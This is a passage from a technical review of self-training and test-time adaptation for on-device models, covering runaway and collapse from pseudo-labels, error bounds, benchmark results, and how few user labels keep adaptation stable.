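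Five years later, Davisson and Schwartz (1970), in *Analysis of a decision-directed receiver with unknown priors*, studied a receiver that must tell two signals apart without knowing how often each one occurs. It estimates this from its own past decisions and uses the estimate to adjust its decision boundary. They called the danger "runaway", in which a series of wrong decisions spoils the estimate and causes more wrong decisions, until the receiver reports only one of the signals. They proved that runaway always has some chance of happening, is certain below a critical signal-to-noise ratio, and is improbable even at moderate ratios.

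To illustrate the critical ratio, suppose both signals are equally common, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the receiver has wrongly estimated one signal's share as 40%.

- If the signals are 2 apart, its next decisions give shares of 45% and then 48%, and the estimate returns to half.
- If they are 1 apart, the shares are 36%, 31%, 23%, 15%, 6% and 0.6%, and the receiver loses the signal.

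The tipping point lies at a distance of about 1.3. Rare events are harder to keep detecting. If falls make up 1% of the windows and lie at a distance of 2 from the other windows, even a detector that starts with the correct share of 1% will label only 0.15% of the windows as falls, and about 0.01% in the next round. At a distance of 4, its estimate settles near 0.9%.

Telephone modems avoided a bad start by calibrating first. According to *Analysis of Decision-Directed Equalizer Convergence* (1980), a Bell Labs paper, the sender conventionally opened with a short sequence that the receiver knew in advance, and the receiver used it to tune its correction for the line's distortion.

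### The two-cluster model

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, built a model of drift simple enough to solve. It has two classes, 0 and 1, which produce numbers from bell curves with averages μ₀ and μ₁. The classifier keeps an estimate of each average and gives each new number the label of the class that makes it more likely. For every class that received labels, it then updates the estimate:

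new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × average of the new examples with that label

The rate α sets how much each batch counts. Estimates of the spread change in the same way.

Hoang and colleagues define a model as collapsed if some classes still occur in the data but the probability that the model predicts them has gone to zero. They consider this state irrecoverable without returning to the original parameters, because a class without pseudo-labels gets no more updates.

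Suppose the class averages are 0 and 2, as in their simulation, and let ε be the share of examples labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. If these are typical examples of class 1, the average of everything labelled 0 is (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × 2 = 2ε. If ε stays at 10%, the estimate for class 0 settles at 0.2. With their α of 0.05, it gets about half of the way there in 14 updates. If the estimate for class 1 is still 2, the boundary moves from 1 to 1.1 and stays there, so the model becomes slightly worse but doesn't keep getting worse.

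Further movement requires a higher error rate. Hoang and colleagues prove that collapse follows if, over a long enough stretch of updates, ε always satisfies

ε > 1 − d / |μ₀ − μ₁|

where d is the distance from the current estimate for class 0 to the true average of class 1. With averages 0 and 2, the right-hand side is simply half the current estimate. An estimate of 0.2 rises further only if ε exceeds 10%, and an estimate of 0.5 only if ε exceeds 25%. The process ends when ε reaches class 1's share of the data, here 50%. By then every example has the label 0, and the estimate stands at 1, the average of all the data.

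This condition doesn't depend on the rate α, which sets how fast the estimate moves. An α of 0.001 would take about 690 updates instead of 14, but with the same errors the estimate would still end up in the same place.

The error rate has to rise as the boundary moves, and whether the boundary moves depends on which examples the model gets wrong. Without interference, about 16% of each class falls on the wrong side of the boundary at 1. These errors hardly pull the averages together, because the class 1 examples labelled 0 are the lowest ones and look like class 0. The estimated averages settle at about −0.17 and 2.17, and the boundary stays at 1. In the simulation, Hoang and colleagues randomly flipped 10% of the correct 1-labels to 0. That put typical and even extreme examples of class 1 into class 0, which raised class 0's average and widened its spread, so the model labelled still more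 examples as class 0. The share of predictions for class 0 rose steadily until the two clusters had merged, whereas the undisturbed version stayed accurate.

Hoang and colleagues name two situations in which real devices make this damaging kind of error, a severe shift and a stretch of data dominated by a few classes, like the evening of rest above. The formula also implies that similar classes merge first, because a small |μ₀ − μ₁| leaves less distance to cover.

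### How fast errors can grow under gradual change

Lighting, skin and electrodes usually change a little every hour, so a model might keep up by self-training at each step. Kumar and colleagues tested this on yearbook portraits of American high-school students. They trained a model to classify gender on 2,000 pictures from 1905 to 1935, and it scored 98% on other pictures from those years but 75% on pictures from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later pictures raised accuracy to 77%, while self-training on the 14,000 unlabelled pictures from the years between, in order, raised it to 84%. Removing regularisation lowered the gradual method's accuracy from 84% to 77% on the portraits, and from 88% to 46% on a set of slowly rotating handwritten digits.

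Their theory bounds how much one step can hurt. Let ρ be the farthest that any example moves in one shift, and 1/R the margin that the regularised model tries to keep. With unlimited unlabelled data,

loss after the shift ≤ 2 / (1 − ρR) × loss before + lowest achievable loss

The loss here counts examples that are misclassified or too close to the boundary. The 2 arises because wrong labels can make the best classifier look worse and a bad one look better. If 3% of the labels are wrong, each classifier's measured error can be off by up to 3 points, so training may choose one that is up to 6 points worse than the best. The factor 1/(1 − ρR) accounts for examples that were classified correctly by a narrow margin before the shift moved them across the boundary.

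The bound on the loss after T shifts grows in proportion to β to the power T + 1, where β = 2/(1 − ρR). If every shift is a fifth of the margin, β is 2.5. An initial loss of 1% then gives a bound of 6% after one shift, 39% after three and 98% after four, which is too high to be useful.

Because a bound can be too pessimistic, Kumar and colleagues also constructed a case in which the loss does grow exponentially. After 2T shifts, it is at least 2ᵀ/2 times the initial loss, up to a ceiling of 0.5. An initial loss of 1% therefore grows to at least 32% after 12 shifts and 50% after 14, even with unlimited unlabelled data and a good classifier available at every step. If the classes are fully separable, the first model makes no errors and data are unlimited, gradual self-training stays perfect because there is no initial loss to multiply.

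Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, found the exponential bound unrealistic, because in practice many small steps often work better than a few large ones. They proved a bound in which the steps add up instead of multiplying:

error after T shifts ≤ ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

Here ε₀ is the initial error, Δ is the average size of a shift and n is the number of unlabelled examples per step. O omits constants, and Õ also omits slowly growing factors. The proof assumes that a small change in an input causes only a limited change in the model's output and loss. Under this assumption, the new model's error on the data it trained on differs from the old model's error on the previous data by at most the size of the shift plus a sampling term, so each step adds no more than that to the error. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended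 the work with a method that generates artificial in-between data when a device has recorded too few intermediate stages.

The two bounds are consistent. The linear bound grows with every shift, including harmless ones, so it must also allow a large error in the case that Kumar and colleagues constructed. For a model that starts without errors, the linear bound is the weaker guarantee, because it still grows by Δ per step while the exponential bound stays at zero. Neither bound gives a number that a manufacturer could put in a specification, because the constants depend on margins and distances that nobody knows for a real sensor.

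Both theories also require each example to move only a little. A slowly slipping headset meets this condition. A user who adds a new activity and does it more often each week does not, because those examples jump to a new place instead of drifting there. Kumar and colleagues tested this second kind of change by gradually mixing in more images from the final data set, and gradual self-training did not help.

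### The same conditions, twenty times

The path length TΔ keeps growing even when a device ends up where it started, so for a camera that sees dawn, noon and dusk every day, it is large after a month. Hoang and colleagues tested how such repetition affects real image models. They showed a pre-trained model CIFAR-10 photographs with severe artificial damage, such as noise or blur, one type of damage after another. They ran through the whole sequence 20 times without resetting the model. Neighbouring images tended to show the same class, as they do in a video.

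The table gives the error rate in per cent for some of the methods. The unadapted model's error was 43.5% throughout, and random guessing would give 90%.

| Method | Pass 1 | Pass 5 | Pass 10 | Pass 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoTTA | 24.6 | 38.2 | 54.1 | 70.3 |
| EATA | 81.6 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 89.4 |
| TRIBE | 15.3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Reset every 1,000 images | 31.1 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 32.4 |

RoTTA, a self-training method designed for streams in which consecutive samples often share a class, almost halved the error at first, but from the seventh pass on it did worse than the unadapted model. EATA, an entropy-based method not designed for such streams, was close to random guessing by the end of the first pass. Under the usual one-pass evaluation, RoTTA would have looked like a clear success.

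TRIBE looks safe here, but on a harder set with 1,000 classes its error rose from 63.6% to 99.9%, compared with 82.0% for the unadapted model. PeTTA, the restrained method Hoang and colleagues propose, stayed near 23% on the first set and 60% on the second. Repetition itself isn't the cause of the decline, since RoTTA also reached 100% error on a stream of more than five million images whose damage kept changing without repeating.

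The failures resembled those in the two-cluster model. By the last pass, RoTTA was labelling almost every animal "deer" and most vehicles "airplane". Classes with similar embeddings in the original model were the most likely to merge, so a developer can partly predict which classes a device will confuse.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) seems to find the opposite. When the same noise came back after 160 batches of other damage, Tent's accuracy on it was 76.4%, up from 74.4% the first time. But that stream had only 256 batches. RoTTA also improved on the 1,000-class set until its third pass and then collapsed, so a short test can't show whether a method will keep improving or soon fail.

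Chance also plays a part, as it did in the receivers. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) ran EATA eight times with fast updates on a stream with an uneven and changing mix of classes, and four runs collapsed. None of the three runs with slower updates did. The error tended to rise as the pseudo-labels covered fewer classes, and a device can measure that coverage without true labels. Confidence is a poor warning sign because the updates inflate it. In a related test with fast updates, the gap between the baseline model's confidence and its accuracy averaged 73 points.

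### Cutting the loop

A model that trains on its own labels learns from imperfect labels, and its updates also affect which labels come next. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) separated these two effects in language models that trained on text they were writing. Over a long stream, this training made the models worse at predicting passages written by people. Machine-written text did little harm, however, when the learner couldn't influence it. When a frozen copy of the original model wrote the text and the learner still trained on all of it, the damage fell by 98.3% in one model and 98.8% in a larger one, even though the smaller model's parameters ended up further from their starting values than when it trained on its own text.

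A model can't detect this problem from its own training error. Luo and colleagues copied the smaller model in the middle of the stream, then kept a single update in one copy and discarded it in the other. The update improved predictions of the text it came from. But in a model that had already been learning from its own text, it also worsened predictions of the next human-written passage.

Text written by people interrupted the process, and it worked better when evenly spaced. When people had written 21 of the 105 chunks in the stream, evenly spaced, only about 7% of the harm remained. With 33 such chunks bunched together, about 60% remained. These percentages won't apply to a camera or wristband model, which has the advantage of getting its inputs from the world and generating only the labels itself.

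A study of wake words shows self-labelling with the loop cut. In Rusci, Paci and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Learning for Personalized Keyword Spotting on Ultra-Low-Power Audio Sensors*, a user records a phrase such as "Hey Snips" three times. The device averages the embeddings into a prototype and then listens. It labels a stretch of sound by its distance from the prototype, with two thresholds:

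threshold = dₚ + τ × (dₙ − dₚ)

Here dₚ is the average distance of the user's own recordings from the prototype, and dₙ is the average distance of three recordings without the phrase. If dₚ is 4 and dₙ is 14, a τ of 0.3 sets the lower threshold at 7 and a τ of 0.9 sets the upper one at 13. The device uses sounds closer than 7 as positive examples and sounds further than 13 as negative ones, and discards everything in between. It then fine-tunes the network once on these examples.

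The table shows the average share of each speaker's test phrases that the smallest and largest networks detected at one false alarm every two hours.

| Phrase and network | Wrong labels among positives | Before | After | With all labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey Snips, smallest | 15% | 62.5% | 81.6% | 99.0% |
| Hey Snips, largest | 1% | 87.2% | 93.6% | 98.4% |
| Hey Snapdragon, smallest | 84% | 68.8% | 84.8% | 100% |
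| Hey Snapdragon, largest | 48% | 82.6% | 94.6% | 100% |

Detection improved by 16 points even though 84% of the supposed positives did not contain the phrase. The two-cluster model implies that so many wrong labels should have badly harmed detection, but several features of the design prevented this. The frozen original network produced all the labels in a single round, so one labelling mistake could not lead to another. Only about 1% of the tens of thousands of negative labels were wrong. Training also required a supposed positive to end up closer, by a set margin, to one of the user's three recordings than to a negative example. Rusci and colleagues argue that this requirement is soft enough for a mislabelled sound to meet without much distortion. Every training batch included the three recordings, which were certain to be correct.

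The gains may be smaller at home. The positive training examples came from speakers who were not in the test, so the network partly learned a phrase from many voices instead of one user's voice. A household would also produce far fewer than the 5,347 recordings of "Hey Snips" available here. A simpler method, training the largest network on noisy copies of the user's three recordings, sometimes worked better. It gave 99.2% for "Hey Snapdragon", compared with 94.6% from self-labelling, but reduced detection to 71.6% for "Hey Snips".

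### When relabelling pays

Cutting the feedback loop also prevents an improved model from correcting its earlier labels. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *HSTTA*, using brain signals recorded through scalp electrodes while people looked at 200 photographs. The model has to pick the photograph that matches each recording. Models trained on a person's own data are right more than 90% of the time, but a strong pre-trained model was right for only 25.7% of recordings from people not in its training data.

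PASLE, an existing method the researchers adapted to this task, gives a recording one photograph as its pseudo-label if that photograph leads the runner-up by a set margin. Otherwise it uses a list of candidates. As training went on, the model's confidence grew faster than its performance, so the number of single-photograph labels rose from 72 to 185 out of 200 while their accuracy fell.

HSTTA first sorts the photographs into nested groups of similar images. If the model rates a cat and a dog about equally likely, the pseudo-label becomes the smallest group that contains its best guess and is likely enough to hold the right image, such as a group of animals. HSTTA keeps a recording's label only if at least one photograph in the group has that recording as its best match among all the recordings. The number of single-photograph labels grew from 41 to 129, and they stayed accurate.

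| Method | Correct photograph ranked first |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained model, unchanged | 25.7% |
| Tent | 28.9% |
| Matching overall statistics only | 31.9% |
| PASLE | 49.4% |
| HSTTA with its first labels kept throughout | 41.3% |
| HSTTA | 59.2% |

Relabelling during training improved HSTTA by 18 points, so the loop did more good than harm. PASLE's labels were deteriorating, but it still nearly doubled the accuracy of the unchanged model. Falling label accuracy is a warning sign, but it doesn't mean that the model is worse than before. Tent included matching the average and spread of the brain-signal embeddings to those of the photographs, but it did worse than that matching alone, so its repeated entropy updates reduced accuracy.

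The task is easier than everyday use. The system can use the fact that the answer is one of 200 photographs and that each appeared equally often, which rules out the uneven streams on which EATA failed. Each recording is also an average over 80 viewings of the same picture.

Errors can also grow when the model trains for too long between rounds of relabelling. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) labelled the emphasis and emotion in speech, starting from a small labelled set. When only 1% of the data had true labels, the F1 score of the pseudo-labels for emphasis fell from about 0.45 to about 0.24 with 50 passes over the data between rounds. Ten passes gave the most reliable labels, though three sometimes did better in later rounds. A model that fits its pseudo-labels too closely also learns their mistakes. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes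 a similar tension between denoising, which smooths out random errors in the labels, and forgetting the signal.

The choice of pre-trained model made the largest difference. Chen and colleagues applied the same methods to eight pre-trained models. HSTTA raised the accuracy of five. Of the other three, one fell from 12.7% to 5.5%, another fell from 8.6% to 2.0%, and the third dropped slightly. PASLE made the same three worse. Low initial accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because a model that started at 14.3% rose to 23.4%. The researchers suspect that in the three failures, the embeddings of brain signals were arranged differently from those of photographs, so a recording's nearest photographs were often the wrong ones.

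Checking whether repeated measurements agree doesn't reliably expose such a model. When the strong model's best guess from one recording session was wrong, it chose the same wrong photograph from another session with the same person 15.9% of the time, against 0.5% by chance. The researchers could tell the helpful cases from the harmful ones only because they knew which photograph each person had been looking at.

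## How many labels from the user keep a self-labelling model stable?

A small amount of human input helped considerably in the wake-word and language-model experiments above. How much a device needs depends on the ratio of human labels to machine-made ones and on how closely the model reproduces its training data.

### The ratio of human labels to model labels

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) analyses a data set that people and a model label together. It starts with n₀ human-labelled examples. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k more. A developer adds both groups to the data and trains a new model from scratch on all of it. Photo tagging works like this when some users tag their own pictures and others accept the automatic tag.

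The analysis follows one number, such as the share of images labelled "dog". Bias here means the gap between that number in the model's predictions and its true value. A training procedure is "consistently calibrated" with error δ if the model's predictions reproduce the number in its training data to within δ, averaged over training runs:

|average of φ(x, y) − average of φ(x, f(x))| ≤ δ

Here y is the training label for input x, f(x) is the model's prediction, and φ is 1 for "dog" and 0 for anything else. If 50% of the training labels are "dog" and the model predicts "dog" for 52% of similar images, the error is 0.02. The condition must hold for every possible labelling of the same kind of inputs, because the labels change as the loop runs.

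If δ doesn't grow as data accumulate, then after any number of rounds

bias ≤ (m + k)/m × δ

With an error of 0.02, the bias can reach 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 if there is one human label for every nine model labels, but only 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 if there are equal numbers of each.

Suppose the bias in the training data has settled at b. A model trained on these data adds its own error δ, so its k new labels have a bias of b + δ, while the m human labels have none. The bias in the data stays at b only if b = k(b + δ)/(m + k), which gives b = kδ/m. The model's bias is then b + δ, which equals δ multiplied by a factor of (m + k)/m. In the example with nine model labels to one human label, where δ = 0.02, the bias settles at 0.18 in the data and 0.20 in the model.

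By the same formula, people must supply at least a share δ/B of the new labels to keep the bias below a limit B. For an error δ of 0.02 and a limit of 0.05, that share is 40%. Without any human labels, the bound on the bias is infinite.

Keeping old data slows the loop, because each round's labels are a small part of a growing data set. If δ stays at 0.02 and the ratio is one to nine, the model's bias is only about 0.06 by the time the data set has grown tenfold. If the device deleted its old recordings and trained only on the latest round, the bias would get halfway to its limit in about seven rounds.

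### Nurses, doctors and the likeliest class

Even the most accurate model possible can have a large δ. Taori and Hashimoto imagine pictures of women in hospital clothing, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to show which is which. The most accurate classifier labels every picture "nurse" and is wrong a third of the time. If equal numbers of its labels and human labels are added to the data, the share of pictures labelled "nurse" rises from 67% towards 83%. With nine model labels for every human label, it rises towards 97%.

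Suppose two thirds of the pictures a model can't tell apart show nurses. If the model labels each one "nurse" at random with a probability of two thirds, the proportion of nurses stays the same on average, but four labels in nine are wrong. Always choosing "nurse" would get only three in nine wrong, but it would label every picture as a nurse. The same choice arises for a wrist sensor that can't distinguish sitting from standing still.

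A device could therefore sample its pseudo-labels from its predicted probabilities, but this works only if those probabilities are accurate. Self-training inflates confidence, as the previous section showed, and when the top class has a predicted probability of 99%, sampling almost always picks that class.

Some networks behave like random samplers without any such step, so their δ can be small. Taori and Hashimoto build on a conjecture that classifiers which fit their training labels exactly tend to reproduce the mix of labels in the training data on ambiguous inputs, even though they always output the top class.

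### Dogs and cooks

The size of δ made a large difference in their experiments. In the first, half of the images showed dogs and the rest showed nine other classes. The data set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images over 90 rounds, and the developers retrained a small network in each round. When the model labelled 80% of the new images, the share of "dog" predictions rose by 0.8 percentage points. When it labelled half of them, the share rose by 0.3 points. Accuracy rose by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the data set was growing. The bias grew more when each model trained on a random 50,000 of the accumulated images, which kept the calibration error from shrinking.

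The second experiment used imSitu, a dataset in which a model has to name the activity in a picture and the people and objects involved. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities for which 60 to 80% of the labels were female, such as cooking. The average was about 70%, but the first model predicted "female" for 90%. With a δ of 0.2, the bound is above 100% even when people supply half of the labels, so it gives no protection. After 16 rounds, the female share was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when it supplied 50%. Activities with mostly male labels moved the other way. The first model introduced 20 points of the bias before any feedback, and the loop added five to seven.

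The bound can also fail in practice, because a developer has to estimate δ. Taori and Hashimoto measured δ on the first model, but this value is too low if another labelling of the data would produce a larger error. In a test with text, the average number of quotation marks in the output rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds when the model always searched for the most likely continuation. This was more than the estimated bound allowed. When the model sampled its text instead, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

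### Where a personal device breaks the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the inputs come from the same distribution in every round. That is reasonable for photo tags, which hardly influence what people photograph. But a wristband's signals change each time its owner puts it on, and the owner also adapts to the decoder. Last month's human labels then describe signals that the band no longer receives, and a δ measured on those signals may be too small for the current ones.

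The m human labels must also be a random sample, so that they have the correct mix on average and pull the data back towards it in each round. If stairs take up 10% of a wearer's day but half of the answers, as in the earlier example, the answers pull the data towards 50%. A good model can tell most stairs from most walking, so its predictions won't shift as far as the data, but the theorem no longer limits how far they shift. Importance weights can restore the mix if every moment had some chance of prompting a question. A simpler remedy is to ask about some randomly chosen moments and count only those answers in m. A fall detector that asks only after its own alerts therefore has an m of zero.

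Even with random questions, a device that trains on everything it records needs a very small δ. A watch that records 14,400 windows a day and gets three answers has a factor of 4,800, so keeping the bias below 0.05 would require a δ of about 0.00001. The watch can instead discard most of its own labels. Training on three answers and 27 self-labelled windows restores the one-to-nine ratio, but the watch then learns from only 30 windows a day.

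### Asking while the model adapts

Test-time adaptation departs further from this model, because the device usually updates its current parameters on each batch and then throws the batch away. Gui, Li and Ji (2024), in *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, proposed asking for a few true labels along the way and gave the setting its name. Their theory limits the error on new data to

λA + B

above the best achievable, where A measures how different the new data are from the original training data, B reflects the limited number of examples, and λ is the share of training examples that come from the original data. This form holds if each group counts in proportion to its size. Without labels λ is 1, so any labelled new examples lower the limit. The limit for the original kind of data is (1 − λ)A + B, which rises by the same amount. Labels from the new conditions can therefore make a model forget the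 old ones, and a method needs some of both.

Their method, SimATTA, gets both from the incoming images:

1. A frozen copy of the original model labels the images on which its prediction has low entropy. These stand in for the original training data.
2. The software takes the images on which the current model has high entropy and clusters them together with the images that already have true labels.
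3. If a cluster contains no labelled image, a person labels the one nearest its centre.
4. The model trains on both groups, weighted by size.

As in the wake-word system, a frozen model makes all the pseudo-labels. Gui and colleagues also checked that low-entropy images resemble the original data. After fine-tuning on 300 low-entropy images, the model's loss on the original data was 0.06, compared with 0.85 after fine-tuning on 300 high-entropy images. On the new data, the losses were 1.88 and 0.77 respectively.

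They tested the method on PACS, a standard set of 9,991 images of seven kinds of object. The model was trained on photographs, then adapted to paintings, cartoons and sketches, in that order. The table shows the error rate (%) during adaptation.

| Method | True labels | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0 | 40.6 | 72.0 | 57.1 |
| Renormalisation only | 0 | 31.9 | 35.2 | 45.4 |
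| Tent, 1 update per batch | 0 | 32.7 | 35.4 | 55.3 |
| Tent, 10 updates per batch | 0 | 32.6 | 42.2 | 79.8 |
| EATA | 0 | 33.0 | 35.3 | 49.7 |
| SimATTA | up to 300 | 23.1 | 29.1 | 24.6 |
| SimATTA | up to 500 | 22.1 | 24.0 | 23.7 |

Renormalisation scales the network's internal values using averages from the current batch instead of the stored ones. The entropy-based methods did no better than renormalisation, and Tent with ten updates per batch did much worse on the sketches. At most 300 labels, about 3% of the collection, nearly halved the error on sketches. Accuracy on the original photographs fell only from 99.7% to 98.8%.

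### One label per batch

PACS is small, and a budget of a few hundred labels runs out on a longer stream. In *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Wang and Ding (2025) limited the questions to one per batch of 64 images. Their method, EATTA, adds a little random noise to each image's embedding and measures how much the model's confidence in its predicted class changes. The user labels the image with the largest change, and classes missing from recent questions take priority. Wang and Ding argue that such images lie between the old conditions and the new ones, so the model can learn from them in one small update, while the highest-entropy images are too hard for that.

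EATTA also balances the single true label against the confident predictions on the rest of the batch. The true label often contradicts the model, so it produces a much larger gradient. EATTA gives each part a weight based on the size of the other part's gradient:

weight of true label = 2 × g₂/(g₁ + g₂), weight of predictions = 2 × g₁/(g₁ + g₂)

If the true label's gradient g₁ has size 9 and the predictions' gradient g₂ has size 1, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8, so each weighted gradient has size 1.8. The method then averages the weights over time.

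*WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) reduced labelling to one label for every two batches. Both papers used ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog, to 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows the average error, in per cent, for the same network, ResNet-50. In one test the network adapted to all 15 kinds of damage without being reset, and in the other it returned to its original parameters before each new kind.

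| Method | True labels per 64 images | Continuous | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Tent | 0 | 70.9 | 56.9 |
| ETA, a variant of EATA | 0 | 56.9 | 52.0 |
| Random image, no balancing | 1 | 60.6 | 56.1 |
| SimATTA | 3 | 54.8 | 54.1 |
| EATTA | 1 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| EATTA | 3 | 51.9 | 51.5 |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 53.3 | 51.6 |
| WISE-ATTA | 0.5 | 54.2 | 52.3 |

One label per batch adds up to about 11,700 labels over the stream's 750,000 images. When the image to label was chosen at random and no balancing was used, the result was worse than ETA's with no labels. With resets, ETA also did slightly better than EATTA with one label per batch and WISE-ATTA with half a label per batch. True labels helped most in the continuous test, where they recovered about three of the five points that ETA lost without resets. A developer who can detect when conditions change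 may get much of the same benefit by resetting the model, with no effort from the user.

Differences of less than a point between the active methods mean little. When Huzaifa and colleagues ran EATTA, they got 54.6% in the continuous test, while Wang and Ding had reported 53.8%.

The benefit of user labels shrinks quickly as they become rarer. With one label every three batches, EATTA's continuous error was 56.8%, level with ETA, which used no labels. With one every five batches, it was 59.0%, so ETA did better on this test. ETA could presumably use true labels too, which would move this break-even point.

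The choice of images to label mattered less than the balancing. Wang and Ding tried other selection rules in their method and left the rest unchanged. On ImageNet-C, random choice gave an error of 54.7%, compared with 53.8% for their own rule and between 59.8% and 61.6% for entropy, least confidence and margin. The order changed on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, paintings and other renditions of the same kinds of object. There, random choice gave 53.5%, margin 51.8% and their own rule 51.5%. Choosing images at random therefore raised the error by one or two points compared with their rule, but it preserves the assumption that Taori and Hashimoto's bound depends on.

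### Asking only whether the model is right

In *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2025) asked the user only whether the model's prediction was right or wrong, since choosing one of 1,000 classes takes time. They cite 2010 measurements by Joshi, Porikli and Papanikolopoulos, in which people took 11.7 seconds to choose among 50 classes, with 12.7% errors, and 1.6 seconds to judge whether two images showed the same thing, with 0.8% errors. At 11.7 seconds each, the 11,700 labels above would take 38 hours.

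BiTTA runs each image through the network four times with random parts switched off (dropout) and averages the results. In each batch of 64 images, the user marks the predicted class as right or wrong for the three images where this average gives that class the lowest probability. Training then raises the probability of the predicted class if the user marked it right and lowers it if the user marked it wrong. BiTTA keeps the latest 64 answers of each kind for later updates. It also trains on its own predictions wherever the output without dropout and the dropout average agree on the class.

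The errors below are percentages on three sets of small, artificially damaged images. The label-free column gives the lowest error among seven methods on each set. SimATTA received full labels for as many images as BiTTA queried.

| Data set | Classes | Unchanged | Best label-free | SimATTA | BiTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 10 | 42.8 | 18.4 | 16.9 | 12.8 |
| CIFAR100-C | 100 | 66.8 | 39.4 | 44.1 | 37.5 |
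| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 200 | 78.8 | 60.3 | 66.7 | 59.2 |

BiTTA's lead over the best label-free method was 5.6 points with 10 classes but only 1.2 with 200. This is consistent with an answer of "wrong" giving less information when there are more classes. It leaves 199 possibilities with 200 classes and eight for a watch that recognises nine activities. For a fall detector it leaves one, so it is as good as a full label.

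On CIFAR10-C, training on the answers alone gave an error of 41.1%, hardly better than the unchanged model. Training on the model's own predictions alone gave 17.4%, and combining the two gave 12.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from self-labelling, and the answers corrected its errors. Lee and colleagues also reversed some of the answers to imitate mistaken users, and BiTTA still outperformed SimATTA, which relies more heavily on its few labelled images. BiTTA's error was 13.1% when neighbouring images tended to show the same class, the condition under which EATA failed in the previous section.

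These gains require computing power that a wearable may not have. On a desktop graphics processor, each batch of Tiny-ImageNet-C took 0.2 seconds with the unchanged model, 4.2 seconds with BiTTA and 45 seconds with SimATTA.

None of these figures come from a person's own device. The images are either artificially damaged or from standard research datasets, and the researchers used the datasets' correct labels in place of a user's answers. The streams of damaged images go through each kind of damage only once. RoTTA also did well on its first pass, so one pass is weak evidence that a few labels keep a model stable for months.

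### When to ask

EATTA requests labels at regular intervals, regardless of whether they would be useful then. WISE-ATTA counts the low-entropy (confident) predictions in each batch and requests labels when the count is high compared with the last 250 batches. Active learning usually looks for uncertainty, but Huzaifa and colleagues reason that a correction is more useful when the model is already handling the new conditions, because an update on a batch full of uncertain predictions is mostly noise.

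A controller keeps the questions within the budget:

current rate = target rate + (labels due so far − labels used so far)/50

Suppose the target is one label per two batches, and the method has used 60 labels after 100 batches instead of 50. The rate falls to 0.5 − 10/50 = 0.3, so the method requests a label only for batches in the top 30%. If it falls more than one label behind the target, it requests one immediately.

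The user labels the image in the chosen batch for which the current model's prediction differs most from that of a slowly updated average of recent models. A large difference means that the model's prediction for that image is still changing. The label is then used to adjust only the last layer. Adjusting deeper layers with one label at a time raised the error, although full retraining worked best for the muscle-signal models, which had several examples of every gesture.

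With one label per two batches on ImageNet-C, spacing the label requests evenly gave an error of 54.9% in the continuous test and 53.8% with resets. Choosing when to ask lowered these to 54.2% and 52.3%. The first labels brought the largest gains. On ImageNet-R, going from no labels to one every five batches cut the error from 58.0% to 53.9%. But ETA reached 54.0% there without labels, so those first labels only made up for a weaker label-free update.

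Even one label every five batches is a lot to ask of a wearer. A watch that records 14,400 windows a day fills 225 batches of 64, so it would need 45 labels a day. It can get by with fewer labels if it updates less often. When Huzaifa and colleagues skipped all updates on batches without a label, the average error on two sets of drawings and sketches rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%. A watch could therefore request three labels a day and update the model only on those three batches, though nobody has shown that three updates a day are enough to follow a real shift.

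Late labels can do more harm than no labels. Huzaifa and colleagues delayed each label by a fixed number of batches and tested a larger network, ViT-B-16, on ImageNet-K, a set of 50,000 sketches. Without adaptation, the model's error on these sketches is 70.6%.

| Delay in batches | Error of WISE-ATTA |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% |
| 50 | 67.9% |
| 100 | 71.9% |
| 150 | 92.2% |
| 200 | 93.0% |

With no labels, the same method had an error of 66.8%, so even a delay of 50 batches made using the labels worse than having none. For a watch, 50 batches is about three and a half hours. The effect depends on the model and the method. ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R rose only from 52.3% to 54.6% at the longest delay, and Lee and colleagues found that BiTTA lost little accuracy when answers came late. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that by the time a late label arrives, the model has changed too much for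 the label to fit. If so, a camera that saves its questions for the evening should also delay its updates until then, so that the answers reach the model that prompted the questions.

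## Can everyday behaviour or a second signal supply the labels?

A device can sometimes get labels without asking the user for them. Someone who taps a button on a phone was almost certainly looking at it, so an eye tracker can use the button's position as the label for that moment. Words, hand movements and passcodes can supply labels in much the same way, with little or no extra effort from the user.

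Such labels help because they come from outside the model. A pseudo-label can correct a model only if it carries evidence that the model hasn't already used. Suppose a person with a brain interface writes "it was very cold", and the decoder gives the third word as "vary" with a probability of 70% and "very" with 30%. A language model estimates how likely a sequence of words is, so it works from the surrounding words and not from the brain signals. If it favours "very" by 99 to 1, and the two sources are independent, their odds multiply:

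odds of "very" = (0.3 / 0.7) × 99 ≈ 42

The label becomes "very", with a probability of about 98%, and training on it moves the decoder away from its mistake.

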